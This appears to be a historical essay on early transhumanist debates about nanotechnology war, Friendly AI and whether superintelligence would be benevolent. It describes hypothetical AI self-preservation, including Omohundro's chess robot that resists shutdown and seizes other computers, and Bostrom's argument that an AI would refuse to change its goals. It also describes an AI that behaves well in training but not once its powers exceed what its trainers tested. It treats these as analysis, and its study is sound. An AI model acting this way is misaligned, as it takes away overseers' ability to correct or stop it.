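Gubrud did not think nanotechnology would immediately make nuclear weapons useless. No material object survives inside a nuclear fireball, and radiation would probably damage nanomachines easily. A country that was falling behind could also build more bombs. The world had made about 125,000 since 1945, and he thought nanotechnology could increase arsenals into the millions. He thought it could also produce devices that poison whole regions with radioactivity to keep nanomachines out, which would kill everything else there too. So countries might own and use the weapons in both columns of the table together.

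Gubrud expected economic trouble to make all of this worse. If countries could manufacture what they need from local materials, they would trade much less and have one less reason to keep the peace. Many people would also lose their jobs, and governments would be able to exploit the oceans and space, which nobody had yet divided up. The *Plan* also recommends an essay by Tom McCarthy on nanotechnology and the world system. When members of an academic mailing list discussed it in March 2000, a contributor from the Institute for Global Futures Research objected that McCarthy kept writing about what nanotechnology "will" do, and that he based much of his reasoning on the premise that it would bring enormous new wealth. Gubrud's economic argument needs a similar premise, since trade would fall that far only if local manufacturing became very cheap.

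### The exchange with Billy Brown

Yudkowsky wrote his post of 5 January to answer Billy Brown, a subscriber who shared his hopes for AI but not his pessimism. Yudkowsky had predicted that researchers would naively publish their work on nanotechnology and somebody would then reduce the Earth to grey goo, unless the threat of it provoked a nuclear war first. Brown (1999) replied that people at the Foresight Institute had thought hard about preventing grey goo. He also said that a nuclear war with the weapons of the day would kill a huge number of people and set industry back to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades, but civilisation would survive and still reach the Singularity.

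Yudkowsky called this reassuring, but asked whether people would have a better chance the second time. He guessed that the industry needed for nanotechnology would recover faster than the internet, and that frightened survivors would be more hostile to attempts to enhance intelligence than to nanotechnology. He then asked everyone on the list not to start a nuclear war deliberately, whatever they thought its effects would be. In the *Plan*, he likewise wrote that nuclear war would probably not wipe out humanity, but would delay matters by ten to fifty years and leave people in much the same position as before.

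Brown had thought they were discussing accidents. The next day he agreed that military use was "another matter" and described two scenarios. Both depend on when engineers learn to automate design, so that computers can turn a general aim into a detailed plan for a machine.

Brown thought that if automated design came well before the first assembler, the first country to put nanotechnology to military use would become the dominant power within weeks. That country could then prevent any rival from catching up, but Brown thought it probably would not act decisively enough. A short arms race would follow, and a war whose only survivors might be some of the winning side's soldiers and leaders. If automated design and primitive nanotechnology arrived together, progress would be slower and governments would have time to adjust. Brown thought the world would then have a good chance of avoiding war,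 because the countries likely to develop nanotechnology first wanted neither suicide nor world conquest.

On 8 January he expanded this into four scenarios. In the first, an AI becomes superintelligent before nanotechnology matters, and the AI decides humanity's fate. In the second, "Nanotech Doomsday", design runs far ahead of manufacturing, and the first assembler overturns society at once. In the third, the two develop together and superhuman minds appear within a decade. In the fourth, nanotechnology matures over several decades. He bet on the third, with a smaller bet on the first.

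Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he would swap the outcomes. He thought primitive nanotechnology was the dangerous kind, because several countries would have it and would fight with "half-baked weapons". Someone who gained mature nanotechnology all at once, he argued, could take over the world without much fuss, and could even evacuate the planet in an emergency. Unfortunately, he added, he expected nanotechnology to start out primitive.

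Brown generally agreed, and suggested that the danger zone lay between slow and fast progress. Institutions can adapt to slow progress, while very fast progress puts the leader so far ahead that nobody can threaten it. In between, technology changes too quickly for governments to cope with, but not quickly enough for the inventor to solve every problem alone, and powerful organisations are likely to panic.

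This improves on both earlier positions, but neither man said how fast progress must be to enter or leave the zone, and they had not settled what the leader would do with a large lead. The leader's hesitation causes the bad ending in Brown's first scenario, and Yudkowsky's scenario ends well because the leader acts without hesitating. By September, Yudkowsky wrote that if Zyvex developed nanotechnology, he would favour its "immediately conquering the world" to stop anyone else from getting it, and that somebody should have done the same with nuclear weapons. A subscriber replied that what scared him most about the future was people who wanted to take over the world to protect themselves from "bad guys".

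History supports Brown's first guess. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the others. In 1997, when Bostrom predicted that the first power with nanotechnology would gain "world dominion", another member, Mark Grant, replied with imaginary posts from 1937 and 1337 that made the same prediction about nuclear weapons and gunpowder. The parody shows that there is good reason to doubt such predictions, but it does not show that Bostrom was wrong, since a lead in nanotechnology might be much larger than a lead of a few atomic bombs.

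Gubrud doubted that any country would get so far ahead. He expected several to develop nanotechnology at nearly the same time, after a race costing billions of dollars, and thought any lead would be a few years at most. He also thought it would be safer for assemblers to come early, before advanced AI could help design what they would build. This supports Brown's original view that slow, primitive beginnings would give people time to adjust. It also conflicts at least partly with Yudkowsky's first premise. Rivals would notice a race of that size, though they might still miss a secret build-up once the technology existed.

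Another member, Dan Clemmensen, saw no point in working out how people would attack and defend with nanotechnology, because he considered nanotechnology without superintelligence essentially impossible. Brown replied that people could build an assembler themselves and, with a great deal of engineering, use it to make materials, drugs, computer chips and very small machines. That would be enough for an arms race, though perhaps not one that ended within a day.

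### How well the comparison holds up

Yudkowsky compared nanotechnology with only one earlier case, the nuclear standoff, and it is hard to say how dangerous even that was. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2% a year, the world would still have had a 45% chance of avoiding one for 40 years. At 0.1% a year, it would have had a 96% chance. Forty years without nuclear war fits either figure fairly well, so it cannot show how much safety came from the weapons themselves and how much from luck.

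The early Cold War also had several features that were supposed to make nanowar inevitable. Gubrud pointed out that American plans in the 1950s relied on a massive first strike if war seemed unavoidable, and that ballistic missiles later cut the warning time to minutes. He thought the Cuban crisis of 1962 came within a few accidents or bad decisions of nuclear war. Deterrence became steadier partly because governments hid missiles in submarines and negotiated limits on their arsenals. People had therefore built, over time, some of the safety that Yudkowsky attributed to the nature of nuclear weapons. They might do so again with nanotechnology, but Gubrud pointed out that they had thirteen years between the first Soviet bomb and the Cuban crisis, and might have much less time with nanotechnology.

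Yudkowsky had a general rule that "Technologies with military potential are *always* used", and he told Jones that countries fight real wars with every possible tool. The Second World War is a counterexample. Britain, Germany and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them against one another on the battlefield, even when Germany was losing. Each feared retaliation, and gas had limited military value. The rule is therefore too strong, but the exception gives reason to expect restraint with nanotechnological weapons only if they would also invite retaliation or bring little benefit, and the second and third premises contradict this.

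Gubrud's main remedy was arms control. He argued that the greatest threat from nanotechnology would be the mass of weapons, and that countries could let inspectors check that nobody was building them or preparing the factories. He wanted these agreements in place before any confrontation began, and ultimately a single international security system. Inspection would be difficult, because by his own figures a country could build a huge arsenal in a day, so it might pass an inspection and be ready for war the next day. Still, he thought people could prevent the war if they gave up settling disputes by threats. Yudkowsky (2000) told people working on the problem that preventing nanowar was "hopeless" in the long run and that they should try to delay it until someone could build an AI. Gubrud's paper gives reasons to think that armed peace would be unstable, but it doesn't show that every political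 alternative would fail.

List members also disagreed about defence. Brown wrote in March 2000 that fully mature nanotechnology would favour the defender, and that the problem was surviving until then. Early on, people would depend entirely on defensive machines, which would have to be clearly better than the attackers because they would be fighting in and around fragile human bodies. Yudkowsky's standard of a shield against everything is very demanding. People have never had a complete defence against nuclear missiles, and deterrence did not depend on one.

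The risk of war also depends heavily on how suddenly the technology arrives. With a doubling time of a month instead of 15 minutes, a country that started an hour late would be only about 0.1% behind. Gubrud accepted that early systems would probably be slower and might need special facilities, such as vats of fluid. In December 1998 Brown had argued that someone would still have to design everything an assembler could make, and that the complexity would overwhelm even the computers of 2020. A month later he listed the conditions for a sudden breakthrough: automated engineering must be very easy, nanotechnology must be manageable to design, computers must be very fast, and the first working assembler must be hard to build for some other reason. Without that last condition, people would build early versions as they went along, rather than accumulate finished designs that no machine could yet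 make.

Yudkowsky thought primitive nanotechnology was dangerous enough, so his argument did not depend on the most sudden version. Even so, his timetable left very little time for diplomacy, because replicating weapons would appear three months after the first assembler. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, later reviewed the risks and ranked them in a similar order without adopting such a timetable. It judged that precise molecular manufacturing would probably make new weapons much easier to develop and to produce cheaply in large numbers, but that it was highly uncertain whether anyone could make grey goo.

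Even a terrible war might leave survivors. Brown expected some on the winning side, and Yudkowsky thought a dictatorship might arise instead of a war. Under Bostrom's definition, a dictatorship would count as an existential disaster if it lasted forever, but not if it fell after a century. War would lead to extinction only if the weapons kept killing after the governments that released them had collapsed, or if the victors wiped out everyone else and then themselves. These writers said much less about how a war could cause extinction than about why one would start.

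In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture. He could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take to write. He did not know how governments would react, or even how he would react himself, though he had known about the idea since he was eleven. He imagined powerful organisations racing to develop weapons and using them for blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside those organisations tried to seize control.

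A danger can be serious even if nobody can describe how it will unfold. In 1910 a careful observer could have said that Europe's alliances and mobilisation plans made a great war likely, without knowing that it would start with a murder in Sarajevo. But Yudkowsky's ignorance went beyond how a war would start. The second premise, that the first to strike has a large advantage, depends on what the weapons can do at some stage of their development, and he had just said that he did not know this. His ignorance is a reason to take the danger seriously, because it also means that nobody could show the weapons would be safe. But it doesn't justify the confidence of his January post, in which he wrote that the world "will blow up" as a logical consequence. The *Plan* is more careful, and refers to "a significant probability" that humanity would be wiped out.

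## Arguments that a superintelligence would not automatically be kind

Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to arrive before nanowar, which only makes sense if the superintelligence would be less dangerous than the war. In the late 1990s he was sure it would be, because he thought a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be far more ethical. By 2008 he had abandoned this view and thought a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity unless its designers had deliberately and correctly given it goals that include people's welfare. Bostrom had published a similar argument in 2003. Their arguments do not depend on nanotechnology, and people still disagree about them.

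### Why greater intelligence seemed to bring better ethics

In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled someone telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, and asking how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. The young Yudkowsky thought the objection was obviously false, because he had used his intelligence to work out his own code of ethics, and because nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about whether to cooperate with someone who might cheat, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence must imply "supermorality".

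His examples show that a mind needs some intelligence to think about ethics, but not that intelligence is enough to make it behave well. A good swindler also understands the Prisoner's Dilemma but still cheats.

Yudkowsky gave a more careful version in the *Principles*. He wrote that he would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years, and that a Neanderthal could not have followed a modern argument about morality. He expected that at least as many fundamental arguments were still undiscovered. He concluded that people should expect to be wrong about the deepest questions, and should want a mind that can do better. If those questions have answers, this is a good reason to ask a superintelligence for its opinion, but showing that it would act on the answers would take a separate argument.

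Yudkowsky was willing to leave the future to a superintelligence without knowing what it would do. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he wrote that humanity's role is to "become or create our successors". On the Extropians' list that December, he described the purpose of AI as ending human history before it got ugly. He wrote that nobody knew what would come afterwards, but that it was probably better than the alternative. Others were more optimistic. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* promised general enlightenment, an end to suffering, and something about as close to utopia as possible.

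Yudkowsky also had an argument, which he called "formal", for building a superintelligence even though nobody could say what morality is. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) and dated it to 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none, and every outcome is worth zero.
2. If it has none, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility gives nobody a reason to do anything.
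3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. They have argued about it for 2,500 years without success, so they probably need a superintelligence to find it.
5. Someone who objects that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right, or that nothing is right. Neither is a reason to stop.

The second and third steps are a calculation of expected value. Suppose that p is the probability that life has a meaning, and U is the value of some action if it does:

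E = p × U + (1 − p) × 0 = p × U

The same p multiplies every action's value, so it cannot change which action is best. In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that the argument works equally well if every outcome in a meaningless world is worth 100 instead of zero. The arithmetic still holds, because adding the same amount to every option doesn't change their order.

The first step wrongly leaves out the possibility that things matter a great deal to people even though no argument would make every possible mind care about them. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the flaw as treating "right" as a synonym for "universally compelling argument". Some invented numbers show how much difference the omitted possibility can make. Not building the superintelligence counts as zero in every row.

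| Possibility | Probability | Value of building a superintelligence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truths exist, and every superintelligence follows them | 50% | +10 | +5 |
| Nothing matters | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Things matter to people, but a superintelligence need not care | 20% | −100 | −20 |

With only the first two rows, building scores higher than not building, however unlikely it is that moral truths exist. Adding the third row brings the total to −15.

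Dan Fabulich, another subscriber to the Extropians' list, had noticed the gap in March 1999. Yudkowsky planned to start an AI with much the same reasoning, as an "interim goal system" that would search for goals worth having. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Fabulich, 1999), Fabulich objected that "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" are not the only choices. His own goals were real, he wrote, but they had value only to him. An AI could therefore share none of them without making a logical error. This argument contains most of what Yudkowsky later accepted, and it was available to him more than a year before the Singularity Institute was founded.

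Yudkowsky also had an answer to David Hume's objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from statements that contain none. He replied that similar reasoning would prove that nothing exists, because every cause would need an earlier cause. Since things do exist, he expected that morality too had some starting point, which humans could not understand but a superintelligence could. He guessed that it involved unknown physics, perhaps the same physics that explains consciousness. In 2008 he said he had been making clever plans around a hole in his understanding.

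### Extinction as a possible right answer

Yudkowsky accepted that people might not survive the arrival of superintelligence. In the *Principles*, he called the best outcome Apotheosis, meaning endless growth for every human being, but accepted that it might be unattainable. In the scenario he thought people most commonly imagined, all superintelligences end up serving certain goals under which human beings have no value, "so we get broken up into spare atoms". He added that the superintelligences might be right, in which case people who became intelligent enough to understand the question would agree and commit suicide.

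This explains why he could accept the "Shiva-Singularity". He thought even a mind that exterminated humanity would probably have a good reason. He refused to hope for an Apotheosis that conflicted with "the ultimate good". He also wrote that people could rely on intelligence "not being blindly destructive", so he was fairly sure that if humanity died, it would not be by mistake.

Under Bostrom's definition, this outcome might not be an existential disaster, because intelligent life from Earth would continue in the superintelligence and might achieve more than people ever could. That is reassuring only if the superintelligence does something worthwhile, and Yudkowsky was relying on the belief that it could hardly do otherwise.

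Another objection is moral and does not depend on that belief. Yudkowsky was willing to share humanity's fate and required the same of every singularitarian. But accepting a risk of death for oneself does not give anyone the right to impose it on six billion others, most of whom had never heard of the Singularity.

### The invention of Friendly AI

In September 2000, two months after the institute's founding, Yudkowsky took a break from *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design for a self-improving AI, to write a small paper on how to make one friendly. He announced the result on 18 April 2001 in a post titled *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The paper had taken eight months and was more than twice as long as the rest of *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

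Much of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) concerns how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. If you hit a person, he gets angry and may hit back, because his ancestors lived in groups where people who never retaliated fared badly. An AI has no such ancestors, so it would not resent its programmers or want to rule them unless somebody built those desires into it or it found some other reason to act that way. Yudkowsky therefore rejected the usual film plot, in which a machine rebels because it hates being a slave.

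The same reasoning applies to kindness. People care about their children and friends because of their evolutionary history, which an AI would not share. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers and exterminates humanity along the way, even though it has nothing against people. Bostrom used almost the same example in *Existential Risks* the following year.

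Yudkowsky did not think rules or restraints would solve this. In *What is Friendly AI?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which appeared on Kurzweil's website, he compared adding safeguards to charging at a locked door and finding it open, because a well-designed AI would have no wish to do harm that needed restraining. He also wrote, "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

Programmers make mistakes, so Yudkowsky also needed a way for the AI to correct them. A goal that an AI pursues for its own sake is a supergoal, and the steps towards it are subgoals. An ordinary system improves its subgoals as it learns more about the world. If its supergoal is to cure malaria and a drug fails, it tries another drug. But it has no reason to change a badly chosen supergoal, since it judges every change by that same goal. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat what the programmers wrote as evidence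 of what they were trying to achieve, so that it could notice when they had expressed themselves badly. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, he thought such a system could overcome errors in its supergoals, the structure of its goal system and even the philosophy behind it. He also proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the AI would delay its own rapid improvement while the programmers caught up.

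If this worked, the programmers would only have to be roughly right. But they would still have to get the correcting mechanism right, because an AI with a faulty one might not detect its own errors.

In the revised *Principles*, dated 19 April 2001, the day after the announcement, Yudkowsky recalled having once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", which he now marked "probably true", and that this would take a form people recognise as kindness, which he now marked "unknown". So he had spent eight months designing a way to make a superintelligence good while still thinking it would probably be good anyway. He now had a second plan, which was to choose Apotheosis as his meaning if there was no objective morality to find. He later described Friendly AI at this stage as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless.

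### When he changed his mind

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, tells the story more briefly in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman. In her account, within eight months of founding the institute, or by about March 2001, Yudkowsky had begun to worry that AI might not be good for people. That fits the months in which he was writing about Friendly AI. But that is when the worry began, and the *Principles* show that he had not given up the old belief by the end of April. Some of their optimistic passages may be older, since he had already written in October 2000 that the *Principles* "need revision", but the words "probably true" appear in a sentence about how his opinion had changed.

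Yudkowsky described the change in a series of posts in September 2008, first published on the blog *Overcoming Bias* and now on LessWrong. He remembered it as slow. At first he only added Friendly AI to his existing plans, and changing his views gradually spared him from admitting one big mistake. He wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that in 2002 he still imagined minds that were improved versions of the human mind.

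A science-fiction story he was trying to write finally changed this. It involved something like an "Outcome Pump", a physical effect that steers events towards a particular result without thinking. In a separate post from 2007, he imagined using such a device to get your mother out of a burning building. You ask it to move her far from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body clear. This is exactly what you asked for, but the device has no understanding of what you wanted and no mind you could appeal to. Once he could picture a powerful process that hits its target without any understanding, he could picture a superintelligence the same way, and had less reason to suppose that it would share his concerns.

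*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes Yudkowsky's realisation that he had to stop and admit he did not know how to build an AI safely. He had first encountered the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and had avoided this admission for six years, which puts the realisation around 2002. It also changed what he wanted the institute to do.

In 2008 he wrote that his younger self had assumed AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. Even when he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he "still believed the Singularity was invulnerable". This account conflicts with the older *Principles*, which openly discuss a superintelligence that kills everyone. Both may be accurate if he counted only a mistaken or pointless extinction as a danger. Someone who did not share his philosophy would have said that he knew about the danger and went ahead.

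The documents from the time are better evidence of what Yudkowsky believed than his later posts. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he warned that he didn't trust his reconstruction of his old reasoning, and asked readers not to make him reread his early writings because it was too painful. He also wrote these posts to teach clear thinking, and a story about a clever young man's foolish mistake suits that purpose well. But the posts embarrassed him, and Fabulich's 1999 objection confirms that Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in public.

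### Paperclips and other goals

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) warned against imagining a superintelligence as a very clever person. Its only goal could be to serve humanity, with no wish to be free, but it could equally be something completely arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence with the paperclip goal would resist any attempt to change it. If programmers built one by mistake, it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

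Bostrom did not expect anyone to want a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips. He used the example to show that a mind's ability to reach its goals is separate from what those goals are. A paperclip maker could be an excellent physicist and negotiator, and would use both abilities to get more paperclips. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", but he wrote that its designers would have to choose its original motives. It might know the best theory of ethics and have no interest in following it.

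Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would not give up its top goal just because the goal was silly. Suppose that your top goal is X, and you are considering whether to change it to Y. You would judge the change by your present goal. Because you would stop working for X if you wanted Y, the change would make X less likely, and you would decide against it. For the same reason, a true friend would refuse to become someone who wants to hurt you. A superintelligence would therefore keep the goal it started with, whether that was to be friendly or to make paperclips.

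Bostrom limited this argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal. Humans have many competing desires and often can't say which matters most, so the argument may not apply to them. He recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal partly because its friendliness would then be stable. Most AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and nobody writes a top goal into their code, so it is harder to know whether they would protect their goals in this way.

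He also described some less absurd failures. The designers might build a machine that serves only them. Or the machine might create what he called a false utopia, a world that looks good to people now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human life. One partial remedy was to ask the superintelligence what people would have wanted if they had thought about the question for a very long time. That helps only if the machine is already motivated to answer honestly and act on the answer.

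Yudkowsky gave his own full statement of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. He began by explaining why people get this wrong. All humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so you can usually predict a stranger by asking what you would do in his place. People then use this method on minds that have nothing in common with theirs. For example, old science-fiction magazine covers often showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, and the artists apparently never considered why a giant insect would be attracted to a human.

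Yudkowsky thought of human minds as a tiny dot in the space of all possible minds. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask what "AIs" will want, because the answer depends on which one somebody builds. He also objected to inferring what a superintelligence will do from what it could do. It could cure every disease, but whether it would depends on its motives. An AI without the right motives could be dangerous without being hostile. He wrote that it would feel neither hatred nor love for people, but could find another use for the atoms in their bodies.

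The *Principles* also raises the possibility that superintelligences would use people for spare atoms, but explains it differently. In that version, superintelligences discover which goals are worth serving, and people turn out not to matter. In the later version, the AI pursues whatever goals its design gives it, without having discovered that they are worth serving, and people die for something that may have no value to anyone but the AI.

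In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Omohundro argued that even a mind with a harmless goal could have reasons to interfere with people. His example was a robot that only wants to play chess. If someone turns it off, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to break into other people's machines. Nobody has programmed it to do either, but both would help it play chess, and it gives no weight to anyone's safety. The same actions would help with nearly any other goal. The argument applies only to a machine that understands its place in the world and makes plans about it. An ordinary chess program considers only the board, so however good it gets at chess, it will not defend its power supply.

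Giving the machine better goals is difficult because people value many things. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined a mind that has every human value except the dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. If a good future requires 20 such features and designers have a 95% chance of getting each one right, they have a 36% chance of getting them all right (0.95²⁰). With a 99% chance for each, they have an 82% chance. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that every feature is essential and that mistakes are independent. A machine that learns human values as a whole might do much better than one whose designers have to list them.

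Yudkowsky divided the ways an attempt to build a friendly AI could fail into philosophical and technical failures. In a philosophical failure, the programmers build what they intended, but it is the wrong thing to build. He imagined a programmer in an earlier generation who tells an AI to bring about communism because he expects communism to make people happy. The programmer has mixed a value, that people should live well, with a factual belief about what communism does. An AI given only the value could find out for itself that the belief is false.

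In a technical failure, the AI does something the programmers did not intend. Yudkowsky retold a story, probably a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network seemed to do very well, but then someone noticed that the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognise the weather instead. Yudkowsky feared that an AI could likewise behave well throughout its training, then do something terrible once it had powers that its trainers had never been able to test.

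### Reasons for expecting kindness anyway

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Some philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, go further and hold that immoral behaviour is irrational, so a perfectly rational being would be good. If they are right, a superintelligence might work out that killing people is wrong and refrain, whatever its designers programmed it to do. Moral realism is a respectable position in philosophy, and the paperclip example does not refute it.

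Intelligence alone would guarantee people's safety only if there were moral truths, the superintelligence found them, understanding them changed its behaviour, and they favoured keeping people alive. In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky thought nearly all of these conditions would hold, but he was unsure about the last. The usual reply to Kantians, who think that understanding moral truths would change behaviour, is that some psychopaths can say what is wrong and do it anyway. A Kantian can answer that these psychopaths don't really understand the words, but then needs to explain why a superintelligence would have to understand them in that deeper sense to be dangerous, since it would need only to be good at making plans.

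Kurzweil based his hope on people merging with their machines, not on moral philosophy. He expected the merger to begin with tiny devices in the brain and continue until there was no clear difference between the two. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that AI would reflect human values because it would be us. He did not think people could control a much greater intelligence by purely technical means, and preferred to rely on the values of the society that produced it.

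A plan to merge humans with AI could fail if a separate AI becomes superintelligent first. Yudkowsky thought this would probably happen, because nobody designed the human brain to accept upgrades, while a programmer can change any part of an AI. Merging also might not preserve what is human in the result. If the artificial part of a mind grows a million times more capable while the biological part stays the same, the artificial part's goals may determine what the mind does. Even preserving a person's values would not guarantee kindness, because not everyone has good values.

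Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought that an AI would develop its values as it grew. Programmers could give it a suitable starting point, but it would learn what kindness means as a child does, by living among people with their guidance. He doubted that anyone could design a permanent goal system in advance, and expected researchers to learn much more by experimenting with early systems.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good parents raise a kind child because evolution prepared the human brain to respond to affection and example. A crocodile raised with equal care does not become kind. Somebody would have to design an AI to respond to its upbringing as a child does. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that researchers who tried to solve this without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things.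 Yudkowsky replied that there was no separate part to add later: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." If Yudkowsky is right, that seems to support Legg's objection as much as his own plan, since it would be hard to study a machine's values without knowing its design.

Goertzel gave a stronger reply in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He agreed that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but argued that engineers start with designs they know, test them, and keep those that behave well. He also doubted that human values are so fragile, since they have changed greatly over history without people losing everything they cared about. The size of the space of possible minds cannot settle the dispute, because nobody knows which part of it engineers will explore. Yudkowsky's story about the tanks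 is a better answer to Goertzel, because it gives a reason why designs that pass every test might still go wrong.

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, and try to increase it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard thought this assumed a stupid implementation, since a superintelligence could easily tell a picture from a happy person. Yudkowsky answered that it would know the difference but have no reason to act on it if its designers had actually rewarded the pattern of a smile. By the time people objected, there would be so many tiny smiles that their frowns would count for little. Hibbard was right that the example depends on poor training, but he still had to explain how to train the machine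 properly.

Language models have since changed the debate, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can usually explain why people would hate a galaxy full of smiley faces. A future AI is therefore much less likely to fail merely through ignorance of what people value. But developers can also retrain a model that refuses harmful requests so that it carries them out, even though it can still identify what people consider harmful. Present systems can therefore have knowledge of ethics without acting on it, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected, though nobody can test whether this remains true of a superintelligence.

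Yudkowsky still thinks it does. He and Nate Soares, who runs the institute's successor, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to a review in Lawfare, they worry only about future systems that would plan far better than any human, not about any existing system. They consider the resulting disaster "horribly straightforward" and want all work towards such machines to stop.

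## Scenarios that joined AI and nanotechnology

A superintelligence that wanted people's atoms would still need a way to get them. In 2000 a program could send messages and perhaps break into other computers, but it depended on people to run power stations, make chips and replace broken disks, so it would have stopped working soon after killing everyone. Molecular nanotechnology would remove this dependence, because a program that controlled an assembler could make its own tools, computers and power supply.

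AI would also make nanotechnology arrive faster. Billy Brown had argued that the amount of design work nanotechnology needs would slow its development. An AI that designed machines much faster than people can would remove this delay, along with the years when early products were still clumsy and governments might have adjusted. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a few years.

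Nanotechnology would in turn bring AI closer, since one of its first products would probably be far more powerful computers. In January 2001 John Marlow, who took part in the same discussions, wrote that he supported nanotechnology, although he thought it the biggest risk of all, but opposed building an AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky answered that nanotechnology would lead to AI anyway. Once people had nanocomputers (computers with parts the size of molecules), creating an AI would take "no subtlety, no knowledge, no wisdom". This would make AI more dangerous, because people who built a mind without understanding it would probably not have given it goals that are good for humanity, and faster computers would not fix that.

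In these scenarios, each technology would soon produce the other, whichever came first. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky guessed that a superintelligence would need a couple of weeks at most to develop full nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, he hoped to have an AI running almost as soon as somebody built a nanocomputer. People would have very little time to deal with one danger before they faced the other. In October 1999, Xiaoguang Li, another subscriber, summarized Yudkowsky's argument that even if humanity survived nanotechnology, the superhuman minds that came out of it would be no more likely to be benevolent than minds designed from scratch.

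A slow start to nanotechnology would not necessarily help. In July 2000 Yudkowsky considered a case in which engineers had to assemble each object painstakingly, so that the first materials cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram and prices fell tenfold each year. At that rate, reaching a dollar a kilogram would take six to nine years. But a nanocomputer would be worth buying even if its material cost a million dollars a gram, so nanocomputers would arrive years before cheap goods. He worried that governments would then classify them as military equipment and keep them from AI researchers, including those at his own institute.

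*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* lists faster AI development among the ways advanced nanotechnology could increase existential risk, but also says nanotechnology could reduce that risk, for example by replacing the most destructive weapons with less dangerous ones.

### AI by brute force

Yudkowsky used "brute force" to mean making up for a poor program with a very fast computer. His example in the *Plan* was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He believed that Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second and Kasparov two, so that the machine was about a billionth as smart and still won. (Deep Blue actually examined about 200 million positions a second, which does not change the point.) A crude AI on a nanocomputer might improve itself the same way, by trying an enormous number of changes.

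Chess is an easy case, since the rules determine every legal move and who has won. Programs are harder to search. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to fill 100 bits of memory, and a computer that tested 10²¹ every second would need 40 years to try them all. Each further bit doubles the time. Brute force therefore works only if the program can tell which changes are promising. Yudkowsky accepted this in the *Plan*, where success depended on the AI having "the ability to understand what needs improving". His answer to Marlow a year later does not include this condition.

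In March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) urged people to delay nanowar and told them how much computing power he needed. He wanted Douglas Hofstadter, Douglas Lenat, Hans Moravec and himself to get nanocomputers at least a couple of years before any war. The first three were well-known AI and robotics researchers. The table lists his requirements, and the last column adds, for comparison, how many Nvidia H100s would match both the speed and the memory. The H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of memory.

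| What Yudkowsky wanted to do | Operations per second | Memory in bytes | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an AI at all | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 1,250 |
| Build one by brute force | 10²¹ | 10¹⁶ | 1 million |
| Evolve a whole population of AIs | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁹ | 1 billion |

He described the second row as a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed, which implies he estimated that one human mind performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The correct figure is still unknown.

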